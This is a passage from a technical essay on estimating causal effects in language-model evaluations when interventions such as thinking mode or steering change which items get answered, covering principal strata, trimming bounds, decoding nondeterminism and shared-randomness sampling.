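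The same thing can happen inside one template. Suppose a template has 100 items and the model answers all of them, 60 in line with the stereotype and 40 against it. Steering then moves 40 of the 60 stereotyped answers to "unknown" and leaves the other answers unchanged. The lean falls from 0.20 to −0.33. Reweighting by template makes no difference, because there is only one template.

Reweighting would identify an effect only under a further assumption. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) describes methods for medical trials that assume patients with the same background characteristics have similar outcomes, whether or not they would survive under both treatments. One such assumption is principal ignorability, which *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (2026) uses to justify weighting. If steering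 only removes answers, the assumption here is that, within each template, the items the model stops answering had the same lean before steering as the items it continues to answer. Weighting by template is legitimate because steering cannot change an item's template, but the reweighted comparison still includes only answered items, and steering affects which items are answered.

With deterministic scoring and paired items, a researcher can check this assumption directly by comparing the original answers to items that moved to "unknown" with the original answers to items that stayed answered. Li and colleagues did this by category. The stereotype share was originally 1.7 points higher on average among the items that moved, and it was higher in six of the 11 categories. That average difference is small, but larger differences within individual templates could cancel out in the average.

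Pairing also makes it possible to group items by what happened to their answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) counts wrong answers that became right, right answers that became wrong, and wrong answers that the model withheld, and compares methods at the same answer rate. For the confidence gate, such a count would show 135 withheld answers and no changed ones. When answers are sampled, an item can fall into different groups on different runs, so the weighting has to be done within items, which requires repeated runs. An intervention that doesn't change the answer rate avoids most of the problem, and Li and colleagues designed a second steering direction for that purpose.

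## Effects among items answered under both conditions

Reweighting leaves some selection within templates. Principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002, avoids this by grouping items by what would happen to each under both conditions. Comparing the conditions within a group gives a causal effect, but data from separate samples do not show exactly which items belong to the group.

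### The four groups

The combinations of S(0) and S(1), which record whether an item gets a scorable answer in each condition, define four groups, called principal strata.

| Group | S(0) | S(1) | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-answered | 1 | 1 | Y(1) − Y(0) |
| Lost | 1 | 0 | Undefined, because Y(1) does not exist |
| Gained | 0 | 1 | Undefined, because Y(0) does not exist |
| Never-answered | 0 | 0 | Undefined, because neither exists |

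The choice of condition determines whether the researcher sees S(0) or S(1), but changes neither. An item that finishes in non-thinking mode and hits the token limit in thinking mode belongs to the lost group whichever mode the researcher runs. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) therefore treats group membership as a pre-treatment characteristic, so comparing the conditions within a group causes no post-treatment bias.

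*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) uses an artificial drug trial to show that comparing survivors can mislead. In the trial, 20% of patients would live with or without the drug, and the drug raises their average quality of life from 700 to 900. Another 40% would live only with the drug and average 600, while 20% would live only without it and average 800. The rest would die either way. Treated survivors average 700, because two thirds of them are patients who would live only with the drug, and untreated survivors average 750. The drug therefore appears to lower quality of life by 50 points, although it adds 200 points for the only patients who have a score under both treatments. It also raises survival from 40% to 60%.

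Rubin also objects to scoring death as zero. If the four groups were equally large, the average effect would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0)/4 = 0, which he says "conflates facts with value judgments". Counting a missing answer as wrong is also a value judgement.

Each combination of condition and answer status mixes two groups of items. Monotonicity, the assumption that the intervention changes answering in only one direction, removes some of this mixing. The last column assumes that the intervention can remove answers but never add them, so the gained group is empty.

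| What the researcher sees | Groups it contains | Groups under monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Control, answered | Always-answered and lost | Always-answered and lost |
| Control, no answer | Gained and never-answered | Never-answered |
| Treated, answered | Always-answered and gained | Always-answered |
| Treated, no answer | Lost and never-answered | Lost and never-answered |

Medical studies more often assume the opposite direction. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* (2026) assumes that telecare never shortens a patient's life, so everyone who survives without it would also survive with it.

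### Trimming bounds

The answer rates limit the size of the always-answered group, and its size limits how accurate its answers can be. Let π be the group's share of all items. As before, a is the answer rate and q the accuracy of the answers given, with subscript 0 for the control condition and 1 for the treated one. Then

max(0, a₀ + a₁ − 1) ≤ π ≤ min(a₀, a₁).

In condition t, the model gives a right answer on a share aₜqₜ of all items and a wrong one on a share aₜ(1 − qₜ). The always-answered group is least accurate if it contains as many of the wrong answers as possible, and most accurate if it contains as many of the right ones as possible. Its accuracy therefore lies between

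max(0, 1 − aₜ(1 − qₜ)/π) and min(1, aₜqₜ/π).

The lowest possible effect is the lowest possible treated accuracy minus the highest possible control accuracy, and the highest possible effect is the highest possible treated accuracy minus the lowest possible control accuracy. Both limits move outwards as π falls, so a researcher who does not know π uses its smallest possible value. If a₀ + a₁ is 1 or less, it may be that no items were answered under both conditions.

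These are called trimming bounds because the calculation trims surplus answers from the top or bottom of the observed scores. Zhang and Rubin derived them in 2003, and Imai simplified several of the formulas and proved that the bounds are sharp. David Lee developed the version that assumes monotonicity in 2009 to study how job training affects wages, which exist only for people with jobs.

If the intervention never adds answers, π equals a₁. Every treated answer then belongs to the always-answered group, whose treated accuracy is exactly q₁. Only the control accuracy remains uncertain, and the effect lies between

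q₁ − min(1, a₀q₀/a₁) and q₁ − max(0, 1 − a₀(1 − q₀)/a₁).

### Thinking mode on GSM8K

For GSM8K at 512 tokens, let S = 1 if the run finished. Nie and colleagues report percentages precise enough to recover the counts. Of 1,319 thinking runs, 493 finished (37.4%), and 488 of those were right (99.0%). In non-thinking mode, 1,315 runs finished (99.7%). Of all 1,319 items in that mode, 1,228 were right (93.1%) and 91 were wrong.

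If every item that finishes with thinking also finishes without it, the always-answered group is the 493 items that finished with thinking. Accuracy with thinking on these items is 99.0%. If all 91 non-thinking errors were on these items, accuracy without thinking would be 402/493, or about 82%. If none were, it would be 100%. The effect of thinking in this group therefore lies between −1.0 and +17.4 points.

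Monotonicity can fail for at most four items, because only four failed to finish in non-thinking mode. The group that finished in both modes therefore contains at least 489 items. Using that minimum gives bounds of −1.0 to +18.4, so dropping the assumption adds one point to the upper bound.

These bounds describe the 1,319 test items. For the wider population of similar questions, the method of Imbens and Manski gives a 95% interval of about −1.8 to +20.8, treating the two modes as separate samples. The paper's figures are inconsistent, however. One passage gives 475 finished thinking runs with an accuracy of 96.3%, which would make the bounds under monotonicity −3.7 to +15.5.

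The range can be mostly positive despite the 36.2-point loss over all items because the group excludes the 826 items on which thinking was truncated. The upper end is unlikely because it requires every non-thinking error to fall on an item that thinking mode finished within 512 tokens, and those items are presumably easier than the rest.

The bounds are narrow when the control condition makes few errors relative to the number of treated answers. In the Qwen3.5-27B comparison, thinking mode got 144 of its 147 finished runs right, and non-thinking mode got four items wrong. If every non-thinking run finished, the effect in the always-answered group lies between −2.0 and +0.7 points. With the 8B model and 256 tokens, about 18 thinking runs finished, all correctly, while 65 finished non-thinking runs were wrong. The non-thinking answers in the always-answered group could therefore be all wrong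 or all right, so the effect could be anything from 0 to 100 points. The two answer rates also add up to only 90%, so without monotonicity the group might be empty.

### When monotonicity fails

Whether monotonicity is plausible depends on the intervention. Raising the token limit under greedy decoding nearly guarantees it, because the model writes the same text up to the old limit, so a run that finished before will finish again. Turning on thinking usually lengthens the output, so it should rarely let a truncated run finish. A prompt that changes the layout is less predictable, since the parser may lose some answers and recover others. Steering meant to shorten traces could also make some runs loop.

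Monotonicity implies that the answer rate must not move in the wrong direction, which Imai points out can be tested. Passing this test does not establish monotonicity. In the earlier example, both answer rates were 75%, which passes the test, but different items went unanswered in each condition. Under monotonicity, equal rates mean that the same items were answered both times, so the bounds shrink to a single value, 50% − 70% = −20 points, although the true effect is zero. Without monotonicity, as few as 100 of the 200 items could have been answered under both conditions, and the bounds run from −75 to +20 points.

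### Assumptions that narrow the range

The researcher can narrow the bounds without a further assumption by using a characteristic known before the intervention, such as item difficulty measured in earlier runs. The researcher groups the items by that characteristic, calculates bounds within each group, and averages them, weighting each group by its share of the always-answered items.

In the original example of easy and hard items, the control condition got 80 of 200 items wrong, and the treated condition got 96 of its 120 answers right. Assuming monotonicity but ignoring difficulty, control accuracy among the 120 items answered under both conditions could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, so the effect lies between −20.0 and +46.7 percentage points. The easy items were all answered in both conditions, and the effect on them is zero. The effect on hard items lies between −70 and +30 points,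 but they make up only 20 of the 120 items. The combined range is therefore −11.7 to +5.0 points, a quarter as wide as the range that ignores difficulty.

Real characteristics may narrow the bounds much less than simulated ones. Freiman and Small (2014), in *Large Sample Bounds on the Survivor Average Causal Effect*, studied a job-training experiment with 722 men. They treated unemployment like death because an unemployed man has no wage. Background characteristics, such as whether a man had finished high school, hardly changed the bounds, though in simulations a single yes-or-no characteristic sometimes narrowed them greatly. A characteristic can narrow the bounds only if it predicts which items go unanswered or which answers are right.

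Freiman and Small also describe the ranked average score assumption, under which people who would survive either way have average outcomes at least as good as those of the other survivors. For GSM8K, the assumption is that non-thinking mode is at least as accurate on the items that thinking mode also finishes as on those where thinking mode is truncated. Non-thinking accuracy on the items finished in both modes is then at least 93.1%, and the effect lies between −1.0 and +5.9 points. The answered-only gain of nearly six points is the largest possible effect under this assumption, so the answered-only comparison can overstate the effect but not understate it. The direction of the error depends on the direction of monotonicity. In Imai's setting, where treatment can save lives but never causes deaths, the comparison of survivors understates the effect.

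#### Principal ignorability

Principal ignorability, which reweighting by template also requires, replaces the range with a single estimate. For accuracy, it means that control answers to always-answered and lost items of the same type are equally accurate. With monotonicity, control accuracy in the always-answered group is then

Σₓ P(x | S(1) = 1) · q₀(x),

where x is the item type and q₀(x) is the accuracy of control answers to that type. In the example, this is (100 × 90% + 20 × 30%)/120 = 80%, which equals the treated accuracy and correctly gives an effect of zero. An equivalent method weights each control answer by the probability that an item of its type is always-answered, called the principal score, divided by that type's control answer rate. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) combine models of treatment assignment, answering and the outcome, so that an error in one of the models need not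 bias the estimate.

Without item types, the formula reduces to the answered-only comparison. When an intervention only removes answers, treating that comparison as the effect in the always-answered group therefore assumes that the lost items are no harder for the control condition than the rest. On GSM8K, a small departure from this assumption would remove the apparent gain. The effect of thinking in this group is zero if non-thinking mode is about nine points less accurate on the items that thinking truncates than on those it finishes. Non-thinking accuracy on the truncated items would then be about 90%, which is plausible.

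Sorting items by difficulty reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the items with the longest traces are probably the hardest in any difficulty class. Pham and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis for methods that rest on such assumptions. The researcher could vary the assumed accuracy gap between always-answered and lost items and report the effect at each value.

#### A proxy for group membership

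Another approach uses a characteristic that helps predict an item's group but says nothing more about correctness once the group is known. Suppose there are two kinds of item. Always-answered items supply 80% of the control answers for one kind and 40% for the other, shares that follow from the answer rates under monotonicity. If control accuracy is 89% for the first kind and 77% for the second, then

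0.8m + 0.2l = 0.89

0.4m + 0.6l = 0.77,

where m is control accuracy on always-answered items and l on lost items. The solution is m = 95% and l = 65%. The method works only if m and l are the same for both kinds.

In their analysis of an HIV trial, Li and colleagues used patients' initial immune-cell counts as the proxy. They argued that the initial count helps predict survival but, within a group, does not affect whether the count later rises. For a reasoning model, question difficulty is a poor proxy because it affects correctness within each group. A question's wordiness might work better if it makes the trace longer without making the problem harder, but that needs checking.

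### Truncation combined with parser failure

If an answer the parser can't read counts as missing, as a truncated run does, the trimming bounds apply unchanged. But a better parser would then change which items are in the always-answered group.

To study all items answered in both conditions, including those with answers the parser could not read, the researcher has to account for the unread answers separately. Li and colleagues assume that, among survivors with the same background and outcome, treatment does not affect whether the outcome is recorded. For a reasoning model, the equivalent assumption is that the parser is as likely to read a right answer in one condition as in the other, and that the same holds for wrong answers. An intervention that changes the layout violates this assumption, as the debate training in Samanta and colleagues' study did.

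Reading the outputs by hand is usually better. Otherwise, the researcher can count the answers the parser missed first as wrong and then as correct. If the parser had missed 20 of the 488 correct answers in the thinking condition on GSM8K, thinking accuracy in the group would lie between 94.9% and 99.0%. The lower bound on the effect would fall from −1.0 to −5.1 points, and the upper bound would stay at +17.4.

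### Grouping items by the length of the trace

Researchers may also want to know how an intervention affects items whose traces it lengthens. Length takes many values, so the groups are defined by pairs of lengths, such as 300 tokens in the control condition and 600 in the treated one. Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Semiparametric Localized Principal Stratification Analysis with Continuous Strata*, study groups of this kind. The effect for a pair is

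τ(m₁, m₀) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M(1) = m₁, M(0) = m₀],

where M is here the length of the trace rather than its text.

For a yes-or-no variable, monotonicity rules out one of the four groups, which fixes the sizes of the others. It doesn't identify the effect for trace length, even with principal ignorability, because knowing that every trace gets longer doesn't determine which control length goes with which treated length. Zhang and Yang model this pairing with a copula, which describes how closely the two lengths are related among units with the same background. They also assume principal ignorability, and average over a small range of lengths around the chosen pair because almost no unit matches it exactly.

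In one of their simulations, the treatment raises the intermediate variable for some units and lowers it for others, so its average direct and indirect effects are both zero. Within groups, however, the effect on the outcome is 0.75 times the change in the intermediate variable. An intervention that lengthens some traces and shortens others could similarly have no average effect while helping one set of items and harming the other.

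But in the equations behind the simulation, only 0.5 of the 0.75 is the effect of changing the intermediate variable itself. The other 0.25 arises because the units' background characteristics influence both the intermediate variable and the outcome. Similarly, if accuracy improves most on items whose traces grow most, the extra length may be only part of the reason.

### The dispute over the estimand

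Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, asks whether researchers study such groups because they care about them or because the method produces them. Pearl accepts that always-survivors can be a genuine research question when death truncates outcomes, but objects to treating effects within groups as the answer to every problem with a post-treatment variable, since "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions". Of the papers on principal stratification that Pearl had read, only one, on hormone replacement therapy, explicitly justified its interest in a particular group.

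Pearl's main example is the direct effect, which principal stratification measures only in units where the treatment leaves the intermediate variable unchanged. The direct effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education would then exist only in families where that income had not affected the father's education. For a reasoning model, the corresponding items would be those where a prompt leaves the trace unchanged. There would be few of them, and they would not show how much of the prompt's effect on the other items bypasses the trace.

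Pearl also notes that membership in the group can change outside the study. On GSM8K, at most 493 items belong to the always-answered group with a limit of 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, 92.8% of thinking runs finish, so the group would be more than twice as large. The statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen raised a similar concern about a vaccine trial in a panel discussion, *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. The trial aimed to estimate the vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in people who would catch HIV with or without it. Nobody knows who those people will be in the next population, since behaviour often changes after a trial's result comes out.

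Devan Mehrotra, who had helped run such a trial, defended the estimand on the same panel, arguing that because the vaccine was less likely to prevent infection, its effect on people who became infected anyway was important. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, also argue that some such effects are of scientific interest. They concede that a related estimand, used to judge whether an immune response can stand in for protection against disease, is not of ultimate interest, but they consider it useful for choosing what to measure in early trials.

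A group is easier to identify if one condition alone defines it. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (2025) gives the example of people who would complete an internet-based programme if assigned to it. On GSM8K, the corresponding items are those that finish in thinking mode, and under monotonicity they are the always-answered group. A system can check whether a thinking-mode run finished before deciding whether to keep its answer. For finished runs, the bounds imply that switching to a non-thinking answer would raise average accuracy by at most about one point, so there is little reason to switch. Choosing a mode before the first run still depends on the effect across all items.

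Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, argue that these groups, known as principal strata, are meaningful only in rare cases of strong functional dependence, and may be inappropriate even then. If a patient's survival depends partly on chance, there may be no fact about whether that patient would have survived under the other treatment. Greedy decoding comes close to the required dependence, because the item and the condition almost completely determine the output. With sampling, an item has a probability of being answered in each condition rather than a fixed place in one of the four groups.

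## Using repeated runs to find the always-answered group

Unlike a patient in a trial, a language model can answer the same question under both conditions, as many times as the budget allows. Trimming bounds are wide partly because researchers don't know which items belong to the always-answered group. Repeated runs can identify these items, most directly when the model gives the same output every time.

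### Reading the group from a paired log

With fully deterministic decoding, one run per condition is enough. The researcher keeps the items with S = 1 in both conditions and averages Y(1) − Y(0) over them. This needs neither monotonicity nor principal ignorability.

With a 512-token limit on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B finished 493 runs in thinking mode, five of them with a wrong answer, and made 91 errors in all in non-thinking mode. If the 493 items also finished without thinking, and k of the 91 errors fall on them, the effect in the always-answered group is (k − 5)/493. The bounds of −1.0 and +17.4 points correspond to k = 0 and k = 91. Matching the two sets of outputs by item would give k, but Nie and colleagues published only the totals.

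They did match items in a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, on 120 GSM8K items chosen before the run. With 512 tokens, the model got 118 items right without thinking and 72 with it. It got 46 items right only without thinking, and none right only with thinking. So thinking gives no gain in any subset of these 120 items, including those that finished in both modes. The two totals alone would not rule out a gain, because thinking could have corrected the two errors the model made without it.

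### How reproducible greedy decoding is

The numerical differences that can change a greedy run's text come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the same numbers added in a different order can give slightly different sums. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast inference software chooses the order partly by how many requests it processes together. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

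Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show such a tie in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. At the same point in the same answer, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model gave differing outputs on more than 90% of the MATH500 questions in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, and on 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

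Differences in length matter most here, because length determines whether a run reaches the token limit. For the DeepSeek model in BF16, the standard deviation in length across the 12 answers to a MATH500 question averaged 2,774 tokens. For an ordinary Qwen model of similar size, it averaged 53 tokens. An item whose trace usually ends near the limit could easily be always-answered on one machine but not on another.

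But different text often gets the same score. Verma tested prefix caching, which reuses stored computations when prompts begin with the same text. Turning it on changed 34% to 47% of outputs on GSM8K, but only 1.1% to 2.0% of items went from right to wrong. With the same set-up, reruns produced different text on 0.86% of prompts.

Larger changes do occur. Nie and colleagues compared two greedy runs of Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode on the same 200 competition problems. The scores differed on 29 problems, 24 of which were right only in the first run, so accuracy was 69.5% in the first run and 60.0% in the second. They attribute this to a change of hardware, but they list the same processor type for both runs, so another difference between the two experiments may be responsible.

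A quick test can fail to reveal that identical prompts sometimes produce different outputs. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, first checked one task, which gave identical output both times the model was loaded. In the main experiment, only 100 of the 180 pairs of runs with identical prompts gave identical output.

Batch-invariant software keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt gave 80 different texts without this software and one text with it. The 80 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Computing in FP32 also helps but roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them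 to 32 bits for each calculation. Another method takes less computation because it recomputes only the last layer in FP32, and only when the top tokens' scores are close. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that this method made outputs in two 16-bit formats agree more often, but not with batches of eight or more.

For a paired log, the researcher should also keep the machine and batch size fixed and run each condition at least twice. If an item's S changes between reruns, it is uncertain whether the item belongs in the always-answered group. The researcher can compute the effect with and without such items if there are few of them, but if there are many, it is better to treat the runs as random.

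### The within-item estimator

When the model samples its tokens, an item may get an answer on one run and none on the next. The result is fixed only for an item together with the random numbers used to pick the tokens. "Always-answered" therefore describes an item and two sets of random numbers, one for each condition, each of which leads to an answer.

For one item, let p₀ and p₁ be the answer rates in the control and treated conditions, and a₀ and a₁ the accuracies of the answers given. (In earlier sections, a was the answer rate over the whole test.) If the draws in the two conditions are independent, both runs give an answer with probability p₀p₁. The control draw carries no information about the treated one, so among these pairs the treated answer is still right with probability a₁ and the control answer with probability a₀. Adding up over items i and dividing by the total weight gives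 the effect:

Σᵢ p₀ᵢp₁ᵢ(a₁ᵢ − a₀ᵢ) / Σᵢ p₀ᵢp₁ᵢ.

In the example of easy and hard items, suppose all items of the same type have the same rates. Easy items have p₀ = p₁ = 1 and an accuracy of 90% in both conditions. Hard items have p₀ = 1, p₁ = 0.2 and an accuracy of 30% in both. The weights are 1 and 0.2, and the accuracy difference is zero for both types, so the formula gives an effect of zero, whereas the answered-only comparison gave a gain of 20 points. The formula also gives zero in the variant where both answer rates were 75%, for which the trimming bounds under monotonicity were misleading.

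The estimator compares each item only with itself, so a change in the mix of items cannot affect it. It requires separate random seeds for the two conditions, runs that do not influence one another, and at least some items that get answers in both conditions. The items that lose their answers do not have to resemble the others.

Selection can still happen within an item. Suppose that half of the model's traces on one question are short and 90% right, while the other half are long and 30% right. Without a tight limit every run finishes, so a₀ is 60%. A lower limit truncates all the long traces, so p₁ is 0.5 and a₁ is 90%. The formula gives a gain of 30 points for this item, although no answer has improved. Reading a₁ − a₀ as a change in the answers themselves requires assuming that, on the same item, runs that finish are no more accurate than runs that don't. That assumption is doubtful if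 long attempts at a question are more often wrong.

### How the pairing of draws changes the group

The 30-point gain disappears if both conditions use the same random numbers. The model then writes the same text in both runs up to the lower limit, so whenever both runs finish, they give the same answer, and the effect is exactly zero. Sharing the random numbers changes only how control runs are paired with treated runs, not the model, the item or the answer rates.

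Pairing can also change how often both runs answer. The limits on the group's share of a whole test also apply to a single item, so this probability lies between max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) and min(p₀, p₁). For an item with rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the possibilities include these:

| Pairing of draws | Both answer | Only control answers | Only treated answers | Neither answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least overlap | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
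| Independent | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Most overlap | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the intervention never adds an answer, so monotonicity holds for this item. That result depends on how the researcher paired the draws, and other pairings of the same runs violate monotonicity.

The overall effect can change sign as a result. For example, suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of item. On the first kind, the answer rate is 0.5 with and without the intervention, and the intervention raises accuracy from 40% to 65%. On the second, the answer rate is 0.9 in both conditions, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. For simplicity, this example assumes that the pairing does not change these accuracies. With independent draws, the weights are 0.25 and 0.81, and the effect is −1.7 points. With the most overlap, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, and the effect is +2.5 points. With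 the least overlap, the first kind has zero weight, and the effect is −10 points.

When one condition always gives an answer, the probability that both answer equals the other condition's answer rate, so the weights are fixed. Non-thinking mode on GSM8K at 512 tokens is close to this case. The weights are also fixed, at zero, when one condition never answers. Nie and colleagues ran 200 GSM8K items at a temperature of 0.7 with 256 tokens, and no thinking run finished, so those runs contain no always-answered pairs however they are matched. Sampling also lengthened the non-thinking answers. Only 55% finished, compared with 92% in their greedy run on 200 items, so the always-answered group also depends on the temperature.

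### Sharing random numbers between conditions

Simulation researchers have long used the same random numbers in both arms of a comparison to reduce noise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, apply the idea to language models. They use the Gumbel-max method, which picks a token in three steps:

1. Draw a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary from a fixed bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution.
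2. Add each token's number to the logarithm of its probability.
3. Choose the token with the highest total.

This method samples each token with exactly its probability under the model. To couple two conditions, the researcher uses the same random numbers at each token position in both.

Suppose the next token can be "so", "wait" or "thus", with control probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the random numbers are 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. Adding each random number to the log of its token's probability gives totals of −0.59, −0.30 and −1.91, so the model writes "wait", which has the highest total. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, the totals become −0.50, −0.41 and −2.01, and the model still writes "wait". If it changes them to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the total for "so" is −0.41 and the total for "wait" is −0.49, and the model writes "so" instead. Small changes in probability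 therefore usually don't change the token. A chosen token also stays chosen if its own probability rises and no other token's does, a property called counterfactual stability.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, when there are only two possible outputs, this implies that a model that gives the better output with probability 0.6 never does better on the same draw than a model that gives it with probability 0.9. If answering were a single choice between two outputs, shared random numbers would produce the last row of the table. A real run consists of hundreds of choices, so the overlap has to be measured.

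PyTorch's sampler already works this way, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues couple runs by giving them the same seed. Mahale points out that a random number generator advances with every call, so the two runs' numbers stop matching once one run has made more calls than the other. Computing each random number from the item, the repeat number and the token position avoids this.

Two other ways to share randomness are inverse-transform sampling and maximal coupling. Inverse-transform sampling gives each token an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is the token's probability, then picks the token whose interval contains a random number. If an early token's interval grows, the later intervals shift, so the same number can pick a different token even where that token's probability has barely changed. Maximal coupling makes the two conditions pick the same token as often as possible, which is with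 probability 1 minus the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). For artificial distributions over 32 tokens at a distance of 0.179, Mahale found 82.1% agreement with maximal coupling and 41.2% with inverse-transform sampling. With other vocabularies and distributions at nearly the same distance, agreement with inverse-transform sampling ranged from 0.4% to 63.1%.

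Two runs can be likely to agree on each token and still produce different traces. If the distance were 0.02 at every token, two traces of 300 tokens would stay identical only 0.2% of the time, even under maximal coupling. At a distance of 0.001, they would stay identical 74% of the time. Once the texts differ, the shared random numbers apply to different contexts and have much less influence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores of very different models run with shared randomness. Turning on thinking changes the text from the start, so shared seeds probably make little difference. They should matter more for mild steering or a changed token limit.

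Sharing random numbers between conditions affects only precision when estimating the all-items effect, but for the always-answered group it changes the quantity being estimated. In the all-items case, each condition's outputs keep the same distribution, and the variance of a paired difference falls by twice the covariance of the two scores. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models on computer science questions, sharing random numbers gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples, and with up to 75% fewer for the most similar models.

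They found a similar problem in rankings based on head-to-head comparisons, where a judge picks the better of two responses. With independent draws, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first among six models, but with shared draws the original ranked first alone.

### Grouping by draw or by item

Dawid and Didelez object that these groups need strong functional dependence. Sharing random numbers seems to answer this objection, since the item, the condition and the random numbers together determine the output, but which draws fall in the group can depend on the sampler the researcher chooses. Gumbel-max sampling, inverse-transform sampling and maximal coupling all reproduce the model's behaviour in each condition exactly. They differ only in which control run they pair with which treated run, so no number of further runs could show which of them is right.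 Corvelo Benz and colleagues write that counterfactual stability may not always be appropriate and needs justification from knowledge of the subject.

Grouping by draw makes sense only when the intervention is a token limit. The limit cuts a run short, so each run can be paired with its own truncated version, and sharing a seed only reproduces that pairing. With a new prompt or a steering vector, nothing comparable determines which control run a treated run "would have been".

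Shared random draws can also hide an influence in a single run. Mahale constructs a chain in which a retrieval step affects the result both directly and through a later step, which normally copies the retrieval but inverts it one time in ten. When it inverts, the two influences cancel, so changing the retrieval with the random numbers held fixed does not change the result, even though the retrieval acted on it. Similarly, a prompt may have influenced an item even if the answer stays the same under one shared seed.

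Defining the group by item avoids the question of how to pair runs across conditions. A researcher could include every item with an answer rate of at least 90% in both conditions and average a₁ − a₀ over those items. The group depends only on the separate answer rates, so it is the same for every sampler. The high threshold also limits selection within items. At most 10% of an item's runs lack an answer in each condition, so the worst-case range for its forced-answer effect is at most 20 percentage points wide. Because the threshold is arbitrary, researchers should report the result for several thresholds.

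The within-item estimator can be read in the same way. Its formula uses only item-level rates, so it is a weighted average of each item's difference in accuracy when answering, with most weight on items that both conditions usually answer. Read this way, it requires no assumption about which draws belong together, and it is the better default for prompts and steering. It still compares answered runs within each item.

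### Estimating the rates from few runs

Estimating a₀ and a₁ for each item is awkward when some items have one answer or none. Let c₀ and c₁ be the shares of an item's runs, in each condition, that give a scorable and correct answer, so that c₁ = p₁a₁ and c₀ = p₀a₀. The item's part of the numerator is then

p₀p₁(a₁ − a₀) = p₀c₁ − p₁c₀.

This form has no division within items, so an item without answers contributes zero. Because the two conditions have independent runs, the products are correct on average even when each rate comes from very few runs. Having few runs per item therefore makes the result noisier but hardly biases it, provided there are many items. With one run per condition, the estimator reduces to the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the items where both runs gave an answer.

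In the example with 200 items, suppose each answer is right with the probability for its type. The standard error is then about 4.3 points with one run per condition, 2.0 with four and 1.0 with sixteen. These figures reflect only the randomness of the runs, because the effect here is zero on every item. Where effects differ between items, the choice of items adds to the error. Resampling whole items accounts for both sources of error.

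Estimates of quantities that are not simple products are biased. If the model answers an item half the time in each condition, the chance that it answers in both runs of a pair could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. With four runs per condition, putting the observed rates into the formulas for these two limits gives 0.14 and 0.36 on average. That range is less than half as wide as the true one, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the pairing hardly matters.

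Grouping by item is also unreliable with few runs, because many of the items answered in every run will be ones the model does not always answer. An item with a true answer rate of 80% is answered in all of four runs 41% of the time, but in all of sixteen runs only 3% of the time. The researcher can use half of the runs to choose the items and the other half to estimate the effect, so that the same lucky runs do not affect both.

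Repeated runs also reduce the numerical noise that affects greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues sampled answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, on six set-ups that differed in batch size and processor count. In BF16, the standard deviation of average accuracy across set-ups was between 0.6 and 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem, and between 0.2 and 0.9 points with 64 runs.

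## Changing the experiment so that both conditions give answers

Repeated runs show which items lose their answers, but not what those answers would have been. The researcher can often obtain the missing answers by raising the token limit, making the model answer when its trace is cut off, or scoring a fixed list of options. Each of these methods also changes the effect that the comparison measures.

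### The controlled direct effect

The controlled direct effect is the effect of an intervention when the researcher sets an intermediate variable to the same value in both conditions. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea to a paper that Robins, a statistician, published in 1986. If the intermediate variable is the reasoning trace M and the researcher sets it to m, the effect is

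E[S(1, m)·Y(1, m)] − E[S(0, m)·Y(0, m)].

The value m could be an empty trace or text the researcher supplies. The forced-answer effect is also a controlled direct effect, but it fixes S at 1 instead of fixing the trace.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains that an experiment identifies the controlled direct effect if it randomises both the treatment and the intermediate variable. The size of the effect can depend on the value chosen for the intermediate variable. In Pearl's example, a drug works for a patient only in combination with aspirin, so its controlled direct effect is positive if the patient takes aspirin and zero otherwise.

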